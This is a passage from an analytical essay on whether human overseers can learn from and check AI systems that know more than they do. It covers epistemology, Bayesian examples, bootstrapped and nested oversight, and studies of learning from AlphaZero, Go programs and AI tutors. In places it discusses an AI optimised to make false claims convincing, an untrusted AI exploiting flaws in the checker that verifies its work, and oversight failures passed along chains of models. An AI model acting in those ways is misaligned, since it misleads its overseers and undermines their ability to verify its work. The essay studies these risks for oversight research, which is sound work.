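Cohen considers the principle that a source can give someone knowledge only if she knows that the source is reliable. If that knowledge must come first, as in premise 2, Roxanne's reasoning fails on the first day. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this requirement leads to an ancient sceptical puzzle, the *problem of the criterion*. To learn that a source is reliable, a person has to know that some of its outputs are true. If she learns this from another source, she first has to know that the other source is reliable, and eventually she runs out of new sources and has to return to one she has already used. James Van Cleve argues that theories with this requirement seem to lead to widespread scepticism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*. This is a reason to doubt premise 2 as a rule for all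 sources, including eyesight and memory, but only a weak reason to exempt an AI that the reviewer started using last month.

Barnett shows that it is awkward to let Roxanne believe the gauge but not conclude that it is reliable. If she is justified in believing that the tank is full, and she can see that the gauge reads "full", she can infer that the gauge is right today. If she has good reason to believe this on each of ten days, she has good reason to believe that the gauge made no errors in ten days, which is strong evidence that it is reliable. Anyone who rejects one of these steps has to say that she may believe something and yet doubt what plainly follows from it, or what it strongly supports.

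Barnett concludes, with some qualifications, that her mistake comes at the start. On his view, people should not trust a questionable source about anything, including its own reliability. If he is right, the reviewer needs a reason to believe the lesson about software libraries, just as she needs one to believe the AI's assurance that it is honest.

In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum finds a different fault, without having to settle whether Roxanne may believe the gauge. He starts from the old idea that an investigation can support a claim only if it could also have counted against it. He calls an investigation "no-lose" if the investigator starts without justification for the claim, knows that the investigation will not justify her in believing the claim is false, and knows that it will justify her in believing the claim if the claim is true. He argues that a correct theory of justification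 would not allow such investigations.

In his illustration, a king has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to entertain the court with stories of his conquests. If the jester has had any, the stories must be true, and if not, he must invent convincing ones. The penalty for disobedience is death. The jester happens to be a ladies' man and spends the evening telling true stories. The king has no more reason to believe the rumour than he had before hearing them, because he would have heard equally convincing stories if it had been false.

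A developer who rewards an AI whenever people find its explanations convincing has given an order similar to the king's. This part of the philosophers' discussion applies most directly to an AI teacher, and it makes the reviewer's position worse than Roxanne's, because nobody has adjusted her gauge to make her believe it.

It also matters whether the errors are random or systematic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Alvin Goldman's suggestion that we would notice if our eyesight were randomly unreliable, because it would give us many inconsistent beliefs. We would get no such warning if it were systematically unreliable. Similarly, an AI that made random mistakes in its lessons would sometimes contradict itself, and an attentive reviewer could catch it. A human simulator's mistakes would be consistent, and they would fall on the questions its audience also gets wrong.

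Roxanne does not know whether her gauge is reliable, but she has no doubts about it. Some philosophers think circular arguments fail only because they cannot convince someone who already has doubts, so they could be fairly lenient with Roxanne. They would have less reason to be lenient with an overseer, because a company appoints one to take such doubts seriously. Melchior argues that a method of *checking* a source has to be sensitive, meaning that it would give a different result if the source were unreliable, even if *knowledge* does not require this. On his view, the reviewer might know the rule from a reliable AI and still not have checked it.

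### How much is it worth to be convinced?

These arguments treat justification as something a person has or lacks, but a convincing explanation can also be weak evidence. Under Bayes' rule, hearing a convincing explanation multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the rate at which true claims come with convincing explanations, divided by the rate at which false claims do.

To use invented figures, suppose the reviewer thinks the AI's exception is equally likely to be true or false. Suppose also that convincing explanations exist for 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and that the AI offers one whenever it exists. Out of 100 true claims and 100 false ones, she would hear convincing explanations for 90 true claims and 20 false ones. Since 90 of those 110 claims are true, being convinced should raise her belief that the exception is true from 50% to about 82%.

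Now suppose that the developer has optimised the AI to convince people. It searches harder for explanations they will accept and finds them for 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones. Of the 185 claims that convince her, 95 are true, so her confidence in such a claim should rise only to about 51%.

| Explainer | True claims with a convincing explanation | False claims with a convincing explanation | Belief after she is convinced | Belief after she is not convinced |
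|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Optimised to convince | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| The king's jester | 100% | 100% | 50% | Never happens |

The optimised AI is slightly better than the ordinary one at teaching true claims, but it is so much better at defending false claims that its explanations are nearly worthless as evidence. An explanation that fails to convince her is now more informative than one that succeeds, because it lowers her belief by 17 points.

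More explanations would help only if they were independent. With the optimised AI, she would need 28 independent convincing explanations to reach the 82% that a single one gave her before, but an AI that has found one misleading argument can easily phrase it in 28 different ways.

The reviewer also cannot tell from how convinced she feels which row of the table she is in. She would need to know how often false claims come with explanations that convince people like her. Someone has to measure that rate using cases where the truth is known by other means, and it may be high. In some experiments, a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong, and a less informed judge questions the adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that with human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

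### When the lesson changes the learner's standards

So far the reviewer has kept the same ability to judge code. But the lesson is meant to change how she judges, so a false lesson can also damage her later checks.

Suppose she is 51% confident that the exception is true and inspects some code it covers. Before the lesson, she would have passed the code for 90% of true exceptions and 20% of false ones, so a pass would have raised her confidence to 83%. But she has since learned that two components are safe together if they use the same library. She now looks for the shared library, finds it and passes the code. She would do this whether the exception is true or false, so the pass is no longer evidence for the exception and she should stay at 51%.

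If she doesn't realise that her standards have changed, she will still give each pass as much weight as before. She will be 83% sure after one inspection and 99% sure after three, although the evidence still supports only 51%. This is like Roxanne buying a dipstick to measure the fuel directly, then marking its scale by reading the gauge.

Titelbaum uses the dipstick as an example of an independent check, and notes that philosophers have said very little about what "independent" requires. He tentatively suggests that it may partly require that the investigator be able to notice a negative result. The reviewer has lost this ability for one type of flaw, in which two components read the same text differently. The flawed code is still on her screen, but she has learned to regard it as safe.

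The AI can also affect which questions she asks. If it talks mostly about which library each component uses, she will probably ask about libraries and may never think to ask about settings. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* treats this as a mathematical difficulty in guaranteeing a low error rate. Because the model's answers influence what the person asks next, a guarantee for a fixed list of questions is not enough, and the guarantee has to hold for every possible course of the dialogue.

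She may even become worse at judging some code. When this kind of flaw was new to her, she might have sent unfamiliar code to a specialist, but now she approves it herself.

### Using weaker systems to vouch for stronger ones

The inductive reply still requires the reviewer to have good reason to trust the lesson, but lets that reason come from another AI. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* describes a version of this proposed by Paul Christiano. An *approval-directed* AI takes the actions that its overseer would rate most highly, and it works best if the overseer is very smart. Christiano's proposal is a way to get such an overseer. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee an agent slightly smarter than itself, which can then oversee one slightly smarter still, and so on up to the limits of the technology.

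In Arbital's example, Hugh is the human overseer and Arthur is the AI. When Arthur proposes an action, the system sometimes asks Hugh to rate it, and Hugh can consult Arthur before he answers. His ratings train a model of his judgement, which supplies the ratings the rest of the time. Arthur is not much help at first, but he improves as the ratings accumulate. His better help lets Hugh give better ratings, which in turn improve Arthur's training.

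The approach resembles a proof by induction. The reviewer would begin with a weak assistant that she can test on code she understands, then use it to examine the lessons of a slightly stronger AI. For instance, the assistant might point out that a setting in the shared library changes how the library reads text, and she could confirm this by running the library both ways. Once she had tested and corrected the stronger AI's lessons, she could move on to the next system. She would not have to rely on any AI to establish its own reliability, so premise 3 would be false and she would not be in Roxanne's position.

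Hugh's and Arthur's roles are less clearly separated, because Arthur advises Hugh on how to rate Arthur's own proposals. If Arthur has a blind spot early on, Hugh's ratings may come to share it and pass it on to a more capable Arthur. Calling the weaker assistant "trusted" is also a problem, because it earned that trust on code the reviewer understood, and she wants its help with a kind of flaw that may be new to them both.

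The main objection is that errors may accumulate. Suppose each handover from one system to the next has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault that nobody notices, independently of the others. After 69 handovers, the chance that there has been no such fault is slightly below one half. Smaller steps are presumably safer, since each overseer has less of a gap to bridge, but they also mean more handovers. In another invented example, there are three ways to get from today's systems to a much more capable one:

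| Number of handovers | Chance of a serious fault at each | Chance of no serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 59% |
| 10 | 3% | 74% |
| 40 | 1% | 67% |

Ten steps are better here than five or forty. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies this trade-off mathematically, under the name *Nested Scalable Oversight*, and derives the best number of steps for given conditions. To estimate how oversight fails, it sets a stronger language model called Houdini against a weaker one called Guard in four games, including the party game Mafia, debates and a contest over hidden "backdoors" in code. In all four, performance at oversight changed with the models' general intelligence regularly enough to model. Researchers can therefore begin to measure the inductive reply, though these games have known winners, and there may be no known answer to check against for the reviewer's new class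 of flaw.

The calculation is too pessimistic if later systems can repair earlier errors, as a more capable assistant might by finding a bug its predecessors missed, and too optimistic if one fault makes the next more likely. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves or their successors, warns that failures may persist from one system to the next when attempts to correct them don't work. It also lists "dependent review evidence" among the things that can undermine oversight. If each system learned its standards from the one before, a hundred of them could approve the reviewer's false exception, and their agreement would be little stronger as evidence than a single approval.

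### Accepting only what she can check

The restrictive reply does not need a chain of trusted systems. A 2022 forum post, *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, asks how people could use an extremely capable AI that they have no reason to trust. They would ask only for things that are hard to fake, such as a proof of a mathematical conjecture, because an AI can hardly pretend to prove something without proving it. They could also request small, specialised programs that they can understand and verify. Some of these programs might help them check more of what they asked for next.

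The post also suggests limiting how the AI can communicate. An AI that looks for mistakes in code might be allowed to highlight suspicious lines or supply inputs that make the program misbehave, but not to write an explanation. The reviewer could run one of those inputs on a test copy of the program and see the result for herself. She would not need to trust the AI, so premise 1 would be false for this piece of work.

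However, the post's imaginary sceptic objects that anything an AI points to can influence what people think about, much as a magician directs the audience's attention. Suppose the AI gives the reviewer fifty attacks and she confirms that each one works. She could then work out her own rule from them without trusting any explanation. But checking each attack doesn't show her that the fifty are representative. If the AI has left out every attack that exploits the library's settings, her rule may contain the same false exception as before.

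A commenter on the post points out that a machine can check a proof that a program meets its specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, but people find it hard to write the right specification, and handing that job to an unfriendly AI is risky. For instance, the AI might prove that two components always read text in the same way when the library has its default settings. Even if the proof were perfect, the reviewer would still have to notice that attackers can change the settings. The commenter adds that the AI might exploit a flaw in the program that checks its work, so these measures reduce the risk but don't remove it.

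With this restriction, the reviewer also loses much of what she wanted. She could have a verified program and still not know how to find the next flaw, just as the colour-blind man knows that the two balls differ but not which one is red. When the AI's work is a forecast, a judgement or an argument about a messy situation, she may not be able to ask for it in a form she can check.

### Believing now and testing later

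On the delayed reply, the AI can give its full lesson. The reviewer can understand the rule and work out what it predicts without knowing that it is true. She can treat it as a hypothesis and come to know it when it is tested. Similarly, Roxanne could rely on the gauge while driving for ten days and then start checking the tank with a dipstick. Her gauge readings from those ten days would not by themselves be evidence that the gauge is accurate, but new readings that matched the dipstick would be.

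The test is more informative if it was likely to expose a false exception. Suppose specialists have already examined 30 pieces of code that the exception covers, without help from the AI or its rule, and found them all sound. If a false exception would let through a dangerous piece one time in ten, there would be only a 4% chance of this result with a false exception, so the reviewer's belief should rise from 51% to 96%. If it would let one through only one time in a hundred, the chance would be 74%, and her belief should rise only to 59%. Even this weaker test changes her belief by more than seven points, compared with about one point for the optimised explanation.

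A learner may get the skills to test an AI's lesson from the AI itself. If the AI teaches her to build attacks and one of them breaks into the test server, the flaw is real, however bad the rest of the lesson was. If all her attacks fail, she has learned much less, because the AI may have taught her only the kinds that don't work on this code. Learning from the system she is judging therefore doesn't by itself make her reasoning circular. Her reasoning is circular if she relies on the AI, or on standards it taught her, to judge whether its lesson passes, or if she would have ended up convinced whatever the truth was.

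If a reviewer has an independent check and will carry it out, trusting the lesson first only delays finding out whether it is right. But the lesson can also interfere with the check. If she is 99% sure, she may see no point in the test, or may explain away a bad result as an unusual case. She could guard against this by choosing the test before the lesson and writing down what would count as failure. A colleague who had not had the lesson could then mark the results.

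Even a delay can be harmful, because the rule determines which code goes into the product while she waits, and a dangerous piece could do damage before any test exposes it. She could limit this risk by sending code that relies on the exception to a specialist until the results are in. Checking the AI's claim that its rule will still work on software written five years from now involves no circular reasoning, since future attacks will show whether the claim is true without the AI's help. But that evidence won't exist until the software does, and the reviewer has to decide today how much to rely on the rule.

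## What do people retain once the AI is taken away?

Suppose the code reviewer believes the AI's lesson for now and plans to test it later. How well she tests it will depend on what she has learned. Her work during the lesson doesn't reliably show this, because copying correct answers gets the same marks as understanding them. To tell copying from understanding, researchers have to take the AI away and give people new cases.

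The nearest thing to a test of learning from a system that knows more than any expert comes from chess.

### Finding what AlphaZero knows

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, for ideas that human players lack. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters.

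AlphaZero has a neural network that estimates who is winning and which moves look promising, and a search procedure that plays out many continuations before choosing a move. As the network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers (16,384 in one of the layers the researchers searched). The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, and that the further a position lies in that direction, the more it shows the concept.

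To find such directions, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with others that it had considered and rated lower. Let *z*<sup>+</sup><sub>*t*</sub> be the layer's numbers *t* moves into the chosen continuation, and *z*<sup>−</sup><sub>*t*</sub> the numbers at the same depth in a rejected one. They looked for a direction *v* that satisfies

*v* · *z*<sup>+</sup><sub>*t*</sub> ≥ *v* · *z*<sup>−</sup><sub>*t*</sub> for every step *t*.

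The dot means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding the results, which gives a score for how strongly a position shows the concept. The condition requires the chosen continuation to score at least as high as the rejected one at every step. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also kept the total size of the entries in *v* as small as possible, which sets most of them to zero and removes irrelevant information.

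A direction found this way might represent an idea every club player knows, or apply to only one position. The researchers started with positions where the final AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version from late in its training chose different moves, because ideas learned that late are likely to be advanced. They then applied two filters.

The researchers first filtered the candidate concepts for *teachability*. They collected example positions for each concept and found an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on the best move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this "student" on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. Other students, trained for comparison on random positions from AlphaZero's games, improved much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

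The second filter was for *novelty*. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from grandmaster games and the same number from AlphaZero's own games through the network, then extracted a set of basic patterns from each collection. A concept passed if AlphaZero's patterns could reconstruct it more accurately than the human ones, no matter how many patterns the researchers used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

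Neither filter tests whether a concept is good chess. A concept passes the first if a student comes to agree with AlphaZero, and the second if it is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. A consistent blind spot that appeared only late in AlphaZero's training could pass both.

### What the grandmasters learned

The published scores are anonymous, but an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each had about two hours to solve puzzles on three or four concepts, four puzzles per concept. They then spent an hour studying the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated, and another two hours on new puzzles without its help.

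The researchers gave no explanations in words and never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated. They thought top players could pick up the ideas from examples, much as chess students do from themed puzzles.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward, provokes Black into chasing it away with a pawn, and retreats it to the square where the grandmaster had first wanted to put it. This seemingly pointless detour weakens the black king by drawing the pawn forward. In one continuation, White can later give up its queen and still come out better, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two of four new ones after it.

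All four players improved:

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| **Together** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** | **+22** |

The changes here follow from the counts. The published table gives the last two players' gains as 16 and 6 points.

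If each player had been as likely to get worse as to get better, the chance of all four improving would have been one in sixteen. Schut and colleagues also compared results for each of the 13 concepts, and players did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, which they call statistically significant. They report a standard error (a measure of how much an average varies by chance) of 0.12, which looks too small. The gains add up to 11 puzzles, and any whole-number changes that fit this pattern would give a standard error across concepts of at least about 0.32. That puts the average gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, instead of seven. The gain is still unlikely to be pure luck, but the evidence is considerably weaker than it first appears.

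A larger problem is that the study had no control group of grandmasters who went without the lesson. The researchers divided the puzzles between the two tests at random, but with so few puzzles, the second set could have been easier by chance. The players may also have learned something more general, such as that the answer to these puzzles is usually a move that looks wrong. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but reply that players at this level already look for unusual moves routinely.

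The study had no control group of human players who spent the same hour on random positions from AlphaZero's games, though the researchers did make this comparison with their AI students. The study shows that experts at the limit of human skill can agree more often with a stronger program after an hour studying its calculations. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the particular concepts, or whether it lasted. The researchers call it a proof of concept.

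### A test marked by the teacher

Schut and colleagues counted a move as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, unless the player's notes gave the wrong reasons for it. In the second test, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which counted as wrong.

The researchers checked the puzzles, but only with AlphaZero itself. They kept a position only if AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning matched the results when it played the position out against itself, and if that estimate stayed steady along the lines they showed the players. For positions with only a few pieces, *tablebases* give the provably correct answer, because every possible line has already been calculated. The researchers removed these positions because they considered them trivial. This makes sense if the aim is to interest a world champion, but it also removed the puzzles whose answers they could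 have proved.

In one position, AlphaZero played a pawn move that forces a draw. The grandmaster agreed that the position was a draw but considered this the worst drawing move in practice, because other moves also hold the draw and give a human opponent chances to go wrong. AlphaZero assumes an opponent as strong as itself, so it does not favour moves that set traps. A grandmaster who acted on this sound judgement in a similar puzzle would have lost a point. In another drawn position, several moves were equally good, which the researchers describe as a shortcoming of their method for choosing puzzles.

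The test was therefore not independent, since its result depended on AlphaZero, the system that gave the lesson. It still provides some evidence of better chess, because AlphaZero has shown its general strength by winning games, and the rules of chess determine who wins. A player who agrees with it more often has probably improved, although the test cannot show this for any single concept. For an independent test, the players could have played the positions out against strong opponents, or an unrelated program could have rated their moves.

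The reviewer's AI may have no comparable record of success, so closer agreement with it would be much weaker evidence that she had improved.

### Professional Go players

The board game Go offers evidence on a much larger scale, though it is historical rather than experimental. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading professionals, and players later gained access to programs of similar strength. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the study used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice.

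Professionals' moves improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. They also played previously unrecorded moves more often, and such moves became associated with better decisions. The players made these decisions in their own games, so the improvement suggests that they had retained something from studying with the programs.

The study has a long baseline and plenty of data but no control group. Every professional lived through the same change, and training and competition may have changed in other ways at the same time. The marking has the same weakness as in the chess study, because programs that learn in similar ways may share mistakes, and players who copied those mistakes would get credit for them. However, professionals can discover that an idea they took from a program is bad when they lose games by using it.

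### When help gets in the way of learning

Randomised trials of AI tutoring can separate the effect of the AI from the effects of other changes. They cover school mathematics and introductory physics, not superhuman knowledge, but they measure retained learning against proper comparison groups.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4. A second used a version that gave hints instead of answers and drew on solutions and common mistakes supplied by teachers. A third had no AI. During practice, the first group scored 48% higher than the students without AI, and the second scored 127% higher. On a later exam taken without AI, students who had used the ordinary chat version scored 17% lower than those who had practised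 without AI, while those who had used the hint version did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

The tutor greatly improved students' practice scores but gave them no measurable advantage in the exam. An organisation that judged its reviewers by their work with an AI assistant could similarly overestimate what they can do without it, and might notice only when the assistant was unavailable or was itself under review.

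The best-known positive result comes from a Harvard physics course. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025), 194 students learned one topic from an AI tutor at home and another in a class built around group problem-solving. Half had the tutor first and half had the class first, and everyone took a test on each topic. The median gain with the tutor was more than double the gain in class, and the effect was between 0.73 and 1.3 standard deviations, which is large for an educational trial. Students took the tests straight after the lessons, so the results are weak evidence of what they knew months later.

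The instructors had written step-by-step solutions and put them in the tutor's instructions, partly to stop it from making things up. The students could not have verified much of the lesson, but their instructors already had. The trial is good evidence that an AI can teach well when people who know the subject supply the content, but an overseer would be learning from an AI because nobody could supply that content.

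Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied a case closer to the reviewer's. They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant, but they did not finish significantly faster. In a quiz afterwards without AI, the programmers who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer most needs.

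Participants who asked the assistant to explain concepts, or to explain code it had written, scored better than those who handed over the whole task. But participants chose their own way of working, so those who asked for explanations may have scored better because they were more interested in learning.

### Which explanations teach

The kind of explanation also affects what people retain. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, compared two kinds in an experiment with 628 people. The usual kind gives reasons for the AI's choice, while the contrastive kind explains why that choice differs from the person's predicted choice. People who received contrastive explanations later made better decisions on their own than people who received the usual kind, and they were no less accurate while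 the AI was helping.

This is encouraging for teaching, because a learner who sees where her own reasoning went wrong has something specific to correct. But a contrastive explanation would presumably work just as well for teaching a false lesson. Suppose the reviewer's first instinct is to flag every place where one component checks a request and another acts on it. The AI could address this instinct with a contrastive explanation of why the shared library supposedly makes some of these places safe. She would probably remember the false exception better than if the AI had merely stated it.

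A more capable AI is not always a better teacher. In *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) had 118 people discuss with a language model how to approach a problem, then solve it alone. People generally did better alone after talking with models that scored higher on standard benchmarks, but there were clear exceptions. The researchers conclude that developers would have to work separately on a model's ability to pass on knowledge. Because people solved the same problem they had just discussed, the experiment measures what they took away from the conversation, not whether they could handle a new kind of problem a month later.

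If models improve faster at solving problems than at teaching, the gap that Christiano and colleagues described between what a system has learned and what it can teach will widen.

### What people keep from a false explanation

In the studies described so far, nobody had made the lessons false on purpose. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave people false explanations. They recruited 160 participants online in the United States and asked them to sort photographs of buildings into three styles that beginners easily confuse: Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian. Everyone first read a correct description of each style, then classified six buildings alone, twelve more under one of four conditions, and a final six alone.

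The main task had four groups of 40 people each. One group had no help, a second saw a label from the language model GPT-4o, a third saw the label with a true explanation, and a fourth saw the label with a false explanation. The labels were always right. The false explanations mentioned features that were visible in the photograph but gave the wrong account of the style. For example, a participant might be told correctly that a building was Art Nouveau but be given reasons that belonged to another style. Participants could not catch the error just by checking whether the features were there.

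| Help in the main task | Accuracy before | Accuracy during | Accuracy after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 |
| Correct label only | 51.6% | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 |
| Correct label and true explanation | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 |
| Correct label and false explanation | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 |

The scores before the task follow from the reported gains. Guessing would give 33%.

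In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, people who had read false explanations did not score significantly lower than any other group after the AI was gone, and they scored about 12 points higher than people who had received no help. They scored 9 points lower than the group with true explanations, but that group had started almost 7 points ahead, so the two groups' gains differed by only 2.5 points. Spitzer and colleagues write in their summary that false explanations impaired people's skill at the task, but their direct comparisons do not show this.

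The claim of impairment rests partly on a different comparison, between people's scores with and without the AI. Scores in the group given false explanations fell from 86% to 63%, a significantly larger drop than in the group that never had help. But the AI's labels were always right, so people could score highly in the main task by copying them, and some of the drop came from losing that option. The group that saw labels without explanations had almost the same drop, which makes it hard to attribute the drop to the false explanations.

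The study may have been too small to detect harm. The fairest comparison is between the group that saw a label with a false explanation and the group that saw only a label, since they differ only in the explanation. The group with false explanations scored 2.1 points lower, and the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported test statistic, runs from about 13 points lower to 9 points higher. Each person classified only six buildings in the final test, so a single mistake lowered their score by almost 17 points. The results are consistent with false explanations doing anything from moderate harm to none.

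The false explanations did affect how people described the styles. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model graded their answers against the correct descriptions. Its grades agreed fairly well with those of two human graders. The group with false explanations averaged 54.6%, significantly below the 62.4% of the group that saw only labels. It also scored below the groups with true explanations (60.0%) and no help (57.2%), but those differences could easily be due to chance.

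So people may have learned to recognise the buildings from twelve correctly labelled photographs while picking up some wrong ideas about why the labels applied. These ideas would do little harm to someone who only had to sort more photographs of the same kind, but they would matter if she taught others or saw a building that they led her to mislabel.

The reviewer is worse off than the experiment's participants in two ways. Participants who paid attention to the photographs and their labels could learn what each style looks like, whatever reasons the AI gave. But if the AI's rule for the reviewer contains a false exception, its labels will also be wrong wherever that exception applies. The participants could also reread the correct descriptions at any time during the main task, which the reviewer cannot do.

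### Feeling that one understands

Learners cannot measure what they have retained by rating their own understanding. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. People then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these devices work and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, and fell further when they had to answer a question that depended on the mechanism, such as how to pick a lock.

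Rozenblit and Keil call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was stronger for devices than for simple facts, procedures or the plots of films, so it is not just general overconfidence. People can usually tell whether they know the capital of a country, because they either come up with a name or don't. It is less obvious when an explanation is complete. Someone who can picture the visible parts of a lock may mistake this for knowing how they work together, and rarely has to explain locks to anyone.

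At the end of the procedure, participants read an expert's explanation, and their ratings went up again. They had probably learned something, but the ratings rose because they had just read a clear account, and a clear but false one might have raised them too. In the architecture study, people's average trust in the AI was nearly the same with true explanations (48.8%) as with false ones (47.1%).

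The Turkish students misjudged their learning too. Those who had used the ordinary chat version did not think they had learned less than the others, and those who had used the tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

Feeling convinced was a poor guide to learning, even for a grandmaster. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, studied the continuations, and wrote that the plan "seems convincing to me". On a new puzzle with the same concept, the grandmaster considered AlphaZero's move but rejected it because of a reply that AlphaZero had found an answer to. Schut and colleagues interpret this as a failure to learn the concept.

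Asking the reviewer to explain the rule back would therefore be more informative than asking whether she understands it. If she couldn't say why a shared library makes two components safe, she would discover a gap in her understanding. But Rozenblit and Keil's exercise only exposes missing explanations. The reviewer might fluently repeat the AI's explanation of the exception, even if it was false, and become more confident as a result.

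### Who knew the right answers?

An experimenter who knows the right answers can find out whether people learned something true. That doesn't help the learners unless they can consult those answers too. The studies differ a good deal in both respects:

| Study | What learners could check against | Answer key for the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Schut and colleagues (chess) | Their own analysis of the position | AlphaZero's moves |
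| Shin and colleagues (Go) | The results of their own games | A superhuman program's estimates |
| Bastani and colleagues (mathematics) | Ordinary course material | Answers known to the teachers |
| Kestin and colleagues (physics) | Ordinary course material | Answers known to the instructors |
| Shen and Tamkin (programming) | What happened when they ran the code | Answers known to the researchers |
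| Spitzer and colleagues (architecture) | Correct descriptions of the styles | Labels from an existing collection of photographs |

The classroom, programming and architecture studies have answer keys that did not come from the AI, so their results are independent checks on what people learned. Those answer keys were possible because the material was already well known, which also meant that learners could look elsewhere for answers. The chess study comes closest to the knowledge that an overseer would need, but its only answer key came from the teacher. When a lesson is new to every human expert, none of them can supply an answer key. The exceptions are fields like chess and Go, where outcomes eventually show who was right.

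None of these experiments taught people a lesson that was right in most cases but wrong in one rare kind, while the researchers knew the truth and the learners had no way to find it out. The architecture study comes closest, but its labels were all correct and its learners could reread the right descriptions. A test of the reviewer's position would have to include code that the false exception covers.

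## Can people tell a sound explanation from a false one?

An overseer often has to accept or reject an AI's answer while looking at its explanation. *Overreliance* means accepting a wrong answer, and *underreliance* means rejecting a right one. In most experiments, explanations have not reduced both errors, even though a bad reason might be expected to reveal a bad answer.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets her verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations instead describe how the AI reached it. Suppose a program judges whether film reviews are favourable and highlights the phrases that influenced it most. If it highlights praise for the special effects, the verdict "favourable" will seem reasonable to the reader, but the rest of the review may call the film terrible.

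Finding a route through a maze can take a long time, but anyone can follow a route that the AI has drawn and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to a class of problems in computer science, called NP-complete, whose solutions are probably slow to find but quick to check. If the AI's route crosses a wall, another route may still exist, so the check can't show that the maze has no solution. If the question were which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect that a route to one exit would help very little, while the shortest routes to all three would help a lot.

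Even a poor adviser can be useful if people can check its explanations. In one example, a person can identify 80% of a set of images alone and an AI only 10%. If the AI's explanations always let her tell when it is right, she can accept those answers and work out the rest herself, which raises her accuracy to 82%.

Fok and Weld tabulated 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair also did better in three other tasks, but in those it did so even without explanations, when the person saw only the AI's answers and its confidence. The pair had no such advantage in the remaining 21. The table fits the thesis very well, but Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves after the results were known, and at least one of the five successes has since become doubtful.

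### The cost of checking

People who can check an answer may still decide not to. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats this decision as weighing the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

In five studies, 731 people had to pick the true exit of a maze from four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

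In the first study, the drawn route reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. The researchers had expected a reduction at 25 by 25 as well. In later studies, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to follow. A drawn route, for example, takes less work to check than one written out as "left, up, right, up". People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money.

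This would explain many of the earlier failures. When someone has to answer a question about a passage, reading the AI's explanation may take about as much effort as reading the passage itself. A possible remedy is to design explanations that are easy to check and to reward people for checking them.

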